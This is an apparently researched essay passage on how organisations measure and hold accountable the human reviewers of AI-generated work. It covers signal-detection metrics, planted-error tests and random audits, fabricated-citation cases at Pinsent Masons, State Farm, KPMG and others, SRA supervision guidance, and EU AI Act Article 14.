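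Showing people failures one at a time can also destroy warranted trust in a system, as with the participant who gave up on Auto Check after one mistake. Training should therefore include cases the system gets right and cover how common each kind of failure is. Preparing this training takes expert time, and a new version of the model may fail on different cases.

### What an approval rate hides

To find out whether any of these remedies works, an organisation has to measure its reviewers, and it most likely already has their approval rates. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty, and each approves 900. Both have an approval rate of 90%, even though one reads the drafts and the other rejects 100 at random without reading any.

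| | Random reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 90% | 90% |
| Sound drafts accepted (of 900) | 810 (90%) | 880 (98%) |
| Faulty drafts rejected (of 100) | 10 (10%) | 80 (80%) |

Correct acceptance is the share of sound output that a reviewer accepts, and correct rejection is the share of faulty output that the reviewer rejects. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often measure only how frequently people agree with an AI system or switch to its answer, and neither rate measures whether people were right to do so.

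A single measure of how well a reviewer tells right output from wrong comes from signal detection theory, which Berger and colleagues also apply to AI advice. If h is the share of right output the reviewer accepts and f is the share of wrong output they accept, then:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who accepts right and wrong output equally often, like the random reviewer in the table, has a d′ of 0. The careful reviewer has a d′ of about 2.9.

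In the used-car experiment, seeing the separate verdicts and explanations made people more willing to accept the overall verdict but hardly better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. When people saw only the overall verdict, they accepted 67.8% of right verdicts and 56.2% of wrong ones (d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.31). With the separate verdicts and explanations, they accepted 77.4% and 64.6% (d′ = 0.38).

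Agreement between two reviewers cannot replace these measures. As Jarmak points out, two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time. Even 90% agreement can mean little, because two graders who each pass 90% of items will agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

An organisation also needs to know what each layer adds to the others. It can measure this by counting the errors that only that layer catches. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. One commercial tool, Refine.ink, caught the most errors that no other system found, though its cost per error caught was high. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also accumulate as an organisation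 added tools.

When layers of checking run in sequence, errors that an early layer removes never reach the later ones. The organisation can compare the layers fairly by running each one silently on the same original items and comparing what they flag.

### Planted errors

Correct rejection is hard to measure on ordinary work because nobody has a list of the errors that got through. The fake threat images in airport baggage X-rays solve this problem because the airport knows where they are. Researchers now test AI reviewers in much the same way, and we can learn from their designs when testing people.

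A test needs sound items as well as faulty ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses four versions of each paper. One is clean, to reveal false alarms. Each of the others contains four errors: one general, one mathematical, one numerical and one in a citation. Spreading the errors over three copies keeps them sparse, as they would be in a real paper. Each error is subtle, clear or blatant, so the results also show how serious a mistake has to be before a reviewer notices it.

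Someone also has to confirm that the planted errors matter. *Tampered ML* (2026) showed human reviewers an original experimental design beside an altered one and asked which was sounder. The reviewers learned what had been changed only after they answered, and then judged whether it was a fair and consequential flaw.

An organisation can't use planted errors to measure how many of a reviewer's ordinary flags are right, because real work also contains errors that nobody planted. *To Err Is Human* (2025) therefore tested an AI checker both by planting 90 mistakes to see how many it would find and by having people judge each of the 316 problems it reported in unaltered papers.

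The biggest weakness of the method is that planted errors may differ from natural ones. Changing a number is easier than imitating a plausible misunderstanding. Test designers may also forget to include omissions. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information from the papers.

### Auditing what got through

A random audit measures the errors that remain after review. The organisation draws a random sample of items that reviewers have passed and has an expert examine each one thoroughly, preferably without seeing the earlier verdicts.

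Suppose the expert examines 300 items and finds no errors. The true error rate need not be zero. If it were p, the chance of finding none in 300 items would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If an audit of 300 items finds no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 items without an error. If the audit of 300 items finds one error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

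A limit of 1% may not be reassuring, because it would allow up to 400 errors in a year with 40,000 approved items. The calculation also assumes that the expert catches every error. If the expert catches only 70%, the limit rises to about 1.4%.

A clean audit does not prove that the reviewers are checking anything. Suppose an AI drafter makes an error in 0.5% of documents and the reviewer approves everything unread. An audit of 300 documents would still find no errors 22% of the time. The organisation needs to plant errors to measure how many the reviewer catches, as well as run audits to measure how many errors reach the customer.

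When errors are rare, an ordinary random sample contains too few of them to show how well a reviewer catches them. Jarmak gives the example of 1,000 items, of which 950 are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective. A representative sample of 100 would contain only two defects, so missing one would halve the measured detection rate. Testing a reviewer on 40 items of each kind gives a much better estimate, but the results then need to be weighted by how common each kind is. If the reviewer misjudged one routine item, ten borderline items and eight defects, the raw error rate would be 16%, but the rate weighted to match the real mix would be 3.5%.

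### Objections to planted errors and slower interfaces

Planted errors take up reviewers' time, but the amount can be small. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day, one of them with a planted error, spends about 2% of their time on it. After 220 working days, the organisation would know that reviewer's catch rate to within about six percentage points. A team that only needs a figure for the whole group could plant far fewer errors. The system must withdraw any planted error that a reviewer misses before it can take effect.

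Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors, and a high score then shows only that they can spot tests. The best protection is to reuse real errors from audits and past failures. An organisation can also test its planted errors by asking people to pick them out from genuine ones. Even convincing fakes may raise reviewers' scores, because people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. The true catch rate might therefore fall below the measured one if the organisation stopped planting errors. This is a reason to continue planting them, especially as reviewers who expect individual feedback tend to check more carefully.

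The objection that slower interfaces frustrate reviewers has better support. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the measures that reduced over-reliance most in earlier work were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Frustrated reviewers may look for shortcuts, such as typing a meaningless first answer to see the AI system's answer.

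But people can find a system pleasant to use and still check its output poorly. The literature-review system scored well for usability, yet a third of its users reported high trust in unchecked output. Islam and colleagues suggest saving the demanding checks for stages where an unnoticed error would do the most damage. In a literature review, these include deciding which papers to include and approving the final synthesis. At those stages, a reviewer might have to open a cited source or confirm particular claims before continuing. Nobody has yet compared such checkpoints with a simple approval button on this system. A good way to do so would be to plant errors and count how many reviewers catch under each design.

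## Failed reviews and who answers for them

When a faulty document gets past every reviewer, the organisation responsible rarely publishes an account of what went wrong. Court cases are an exception, because a judge can order lawyers to explain themselves under oath. One of the fullest accounts concerns two letters that Pinsent Masons, an international law firm, sent to the High Court in London in spring 2026.

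### A rule that did not exist

The firm was handling an application to transfer cases from an insolvency practitioner who was changing jobs. Its draft order would also have released the practitioner from liability, and the judge asked what power the court had to do that for liquidations. The judgment in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from witness statements, internal messages and 59 pages of AI chat records.

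A junior solicitor, called Lawyer A in the judgment, asked the question of an AI tool the firm was piloting. The tool produced a text of rule 12.37(5) that expressly allowed release, but the real rule is about who may apply for a transfer. Lawyer A emailed the invented text to a senior associate without mentioning AI, then had the tool draft a letter to the court that quoted it.

| Layer | What the person did | What the person assumed |
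|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | Apparently never looked up the rule, although five of the tool's replies recommended it | Unknown, because Lawyer A gave no evidence |
| Partner | Said the letter looked "good to go" without checking the rule | The quotation was accurate |
| Senior associate | Gave the letter a cursory review an hour later | The partner had checked it |
| Judge | Looked up the rule on a government website and in a textbook | Such a clear rule would have been familiar |

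The senior associate had once searched the insolvency legislation for this power and found nothing. The associate could have become suspicious but instead concluded that Lawyer A had found something new. The associate also relied on the partner's approval, but the partner had not checked the quotation. The main danger of open checking is that a second reviewer can check less carefully because of a first review that never took place.

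After both approvals, Lawyer A asked the tool again where the words came from. The tool could not retrieve the rule and advised against presenting the text as a quotation. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks but kept the italics and the words "which provides as follows", and sent the letter nine minutes after the tool's last warning. The supervisors did not know about the warnings.

When the court replied that the rule contained no such words, Lawyer A pasted the real rule into the tool, and the tool responded that the firm should admit the error frankly. Lawyer A instead told the associate that the passage had been a summary, and the associate asked for a letter explaining which provisions it summarised. The associate checked the legal references in the letter the tool produced, and they were real. But checking them could not reveal that the letter gave a false account of how the first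 letter came about.

The judge accepted that the partner and the associate had not meant to mislead the court, but criticised both by name. The judge left any discipline to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), to which the firm had already reported itself. The judge made no final findings of fact about the lawyers, but said that a truthful explanation and an apology after the first letter might have ended the matter, apart from the clients' costs.

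### A check that never ran

In August 2026, lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that AI had invented cases in their filings in a Los Angeles lawsuit over a fire-damaged home. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* quotes their statements to the court. The lawyer who prepared the filings had used Irys, an AI tool built for legal work. She wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, an established legal database, and that it "performed an internal cite check". Seven citations across eight filings referred to cases that did not exist, and some quotations did not appear in the cases cited.

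The lead trial lawyer wrote that he had not known about the AI use but accepted "full responsibility for our filings". The reported statements include no account of what checking he did, if any. The homeowner's lawyers found the errors, and State Farm's lawyers then filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658*.

Irys offers citation checking. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* notes that Irys's current documentation describes this as a separate function from case search, though that does not establish which features the lawyer had or saw. A firm can guard against this kind of mistake by requiring lawyers to attach the checker's list of every citation and its result before anyone signs the filing, because a lawyer who has to attach the list will find out if the check never ran.

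In both cases the supervisors did not know that AI had drafted the work. They should have checked it anyway, but knowing would have helped, because a solicitor who quotes a rule has normally copied it from somewhere, whereas a language model can generate the wording without a source.

### Consulting reports

Unlike many court filings, a consulting firm's marketing report has no opponent who gains by finding errors. KPMG published a report on AI and customer experience in October 2025, and its errors became public only in June 2026, after an investigation by GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software. Only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*.

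The report also contained false claims about how UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London used AI. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* reports that the Financial Times verified the errors and that all four organisations disputed the claims. KPMG withdrew the report and began an internal review, according to People Matters. Sending each case study to the organisation it described would probably have exposed the errors before publication.

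GPTZero found fabricated sources in four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. The OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* dates the incident to July 2026. The reports were meant to help partners win consulting work, according to International Accounting Bulletin. PwC said it had quality controls and was updating "a limited number" of citations, but Brandsit's *False sources in PwC reports* notes that the firm did not explain how the errors got past those controls.

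Neither firm has publicly disclosed who drafted the reports, who checked them or what the checkers assumed. AI's role is also partly an inference. Anyone can confirm that a source does not exist, but careless people can also produce bad references, and an AI detector's score cannot prove how someone wrote a text. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in the subject.

EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 after an investigation found that up to 60% of its references were hallucinated. AB magazine points out that the report also contradicted itself, putting unused loyalty points at US$60–100 billion in its summary and above US$200 billion in later pages. Someone who read the whole report attentively could have caught that contradiction without checking any outside source.

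After a researcher found errors in a Deloitte report for the Australian government, the firm issued a revised version that acknowledged the use of a generative AI system, according to Fortune (2025). The revision removed invented quotations attributed to a federal judge. Deloitte maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected, but it refunded part of its fee.

### The strike on a school in Minab

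In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

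Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

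The public evidence does not establish who approved the target, what they saw or whether AI selected it. The pace of the campaign does not show whether people reviewed each target carefully. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but 100 people reviewing ten each would have had more than two hours per target. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets in advance.

If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, another approver working from the same records would probably have made the same mistake. Catching it would have required separate, more recent information about the building.

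### Why caught cases cannot give a failure rate

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a tracker of false citations in UK courts and tribunals. It had 76 entries on September 3, 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*), and 100 by October 28. The entries include suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). About 64% involve people representing themselves, 18% involve lawyers or law-firm teams, and the rest are mixed or unclear. A worldwide database had 1,922 cases by August, according to CalMatters. The Solicitors Regulation Authority received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette.

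These counts don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. The 18 or so entries involving lawyers imply about 36 errors if courts notice half of them, and about 900 if courts notice one in 50. The recent growth could reflect more errors, more use of AI or more suspicious judges. The tracker probably also under-represents real cases that lawyers misdescribed, since these are harder to spot than invented ones.

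Publicly known failures reveal little about how well human review works. Suppose 1,000 AI-drafted court filings each cite an invented case. Reviewers catch 950 of the errors before filing, and judges or opposing lawyers catch 20 of the remaining 50. The public record would then show only 20 failures of human review, even though reviewers had caught 95% of the errors. Such failures help identify weak points in a review process, but an organisation needs planted errors and audits to measure how often its own process fails.

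### What solicitors' supervisors must do

In June 2026, the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, expanded its supervision guidance to address AI, according to Solicitors Journal's *SRA cautions on AI use in law*. The SRA's *Effective supervision* requires "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" of AI-assisted work. An authorised person, such as a solicitor, must keep ultimate responsibility for the work.

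Under the guidance, firms decide how much to review based on the risk of the work and the experience of the person doing it. The guidance does not prescribe a particular check, such as opening every cited case. For low-risk, standardised work, a supervisor may look at a small sample, which should include work that nobody asked them to see. Supervisors must have enough expertise to understand the work and be able to control it in practice. The SRA warns that someone who supervises too many people may rely on formal processes instead of meaningful oversight.

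In one of the guidance's fictional examples, six paralegals use a template to advise clients on leases. The standard lease changes, but nobody updates the template, and the supervising partner never checks the advice. The error lasts more than five years, and the firm is fined £15,000. The example involves no AI, but the same thing could happen if an AI drafted the advice and nobody checked a sample of it.

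The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026) followed in August. It states that relying on AI output would not be a suitable defence for putting false citations before a court. Supervisors may also be in breach if false citations reach a court without adequate review. The notice applies existing duties to a new tool, since solicitors were already accountable for the work of people they supervise.

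American courts can penalise supervisors too. In April 2026 a federal judge in California fined a lawyer mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed AI-invented citations. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) says such rulings appear to be rare.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The SRA puts the duty on the professional who uses the AI system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary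 competence, training and authority, and support them.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since the trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse when the AI advice was wrong. The power to reject output is more concrete, but neither article sets a minimum review time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.4, both will confirm 4.6%. The rule's value therefore depends on how independent the two checks are, but the article does not expressly require the second person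 to work without seeing the first person's verdict.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these areas can do serious harm.

Article 14 would not have applied to most of the failures described here. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and its high-risk list does not generally cover tools that help lawyers or consultants draft documents. Its high-risk duties are also not yet in force. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

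### Control or blame

These rules all rely on a person who can be held to account. People disagree about whether naming that person gives anyone real control over the AI system or mainly settles in advance who takes the blame.

The best argument for naming an approver is that it gives that person a reason to check. In the model by Huang and colleagues, people skip checks because the organisation bears most of the loss from an error. Personal liability moves some of that loss to the reviewer and makes it harder for several people to rely on one another to check, as the lawyers at Pinsent Masons did. People in the Berlin experiments monitored more carefully when they expected feedback on their individual performance. An AI system cannot lose a licence or give evidence, so a court that wants an explanation needs a person to question. In the Pinsent Masons case, questioning the supervisors and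 obtaining the chat records produced an account that other firms can learn from.

The opposing argument is that a signature can leave someone responsible for a system they cannot practically control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb blame and so protect the technology and its makers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies assign them, so the requirement lends legitimacy to flawed systems. Green would make agencies show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

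Penalties may also be too small or too unlikely to change behaviour. The State Farm lawyer had to pay $999.99, one cent below the amount that would have triggered a mandatory notice to the State Bar of California, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. If 2% of filings contain a false citation, a tenth of those errors are discovered and each discovery costs the lawyer $1,000, the expected penalty for skipping the check is $2 a filing. The risk of a damaged reputation or a lost licence is a much stronger incentive, but it too matters only if someone might find the error.

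Fear of blame can also lead people to hide mistakes. Lawyer A's motives are unknown, but the second letter did more damage than a prompt admission would have. Courts and employers can reduce the risk of concealment by treating early, honest disclosure much more leniently than a cover-up.

Blame can fall on the individual even when the organisation designed the process. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court did not penalise the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff, but it made the lawyer pay $2,500 himself. That may have been fair, since he could have opened the cases. But Pinsent Masons also had a policy requiring an appropriately qualified person to check AI-assisted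 work, so a policy is poor evidence that anyone follows it.

Holding reviewers responsible for a missed error is fair, and likely to improve checking, when they could have caught it with reasonable effort. When they could not, the threat of punishment does not make the check possible, and responsibility should fall on whoever chose the system, set the workload or decided what the reviewer would see.

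### Authority, time and information

The first Pinsent Masons letter shows how to apply that test to a particular failure.

| | What a reviewer needs | The supervisors at Pinsent Masons |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to reject or delay the work | Both could have held the letter back |
| Time | Enough to carry out the check | Looking up one rule takes minutes, and the court's question was ten days old |
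| Information | The sources, and a record of AI use and earlier checks | The rule was free online, but nobody told them about the AI or its warnings |

The supervisors lacked some useful information but had everything they needed to catch the error, so it was reasonable to hold them responsible. A reviewer with less time might have a better excuse. If a brief has 40 citations and each takes three minutes to check, the work takes two hours. Someone who has 15 minutes can check five. If the organisation still asks them to sign off on the whole brief, they have to vouch for 35 citations they have not checked.

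Reviewers can also have formal authority that is hard to use. A junior reviewer may be able to reject work but face complaints about missed deadlines whenever they do. An organisation can look at what happened after past rejections, including how often a manager overruled them and whether the reviewer suffered for it. An absence of rejections is ambiguous, because the work may have been sound. Planting errors would show whether reviewers are willing to stop faulty work.

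Information is the hardest of the three to supply when the reviewer's only source is the AI system or the data behind it. A lawyer can check the AI system's work against the statute, but someone approving a target from an outdated record cannot find the mistake by reading the record more carefully. If the organisation cannot provide a separate source, it should not count that person's approval as a check on whether the record is accurate.
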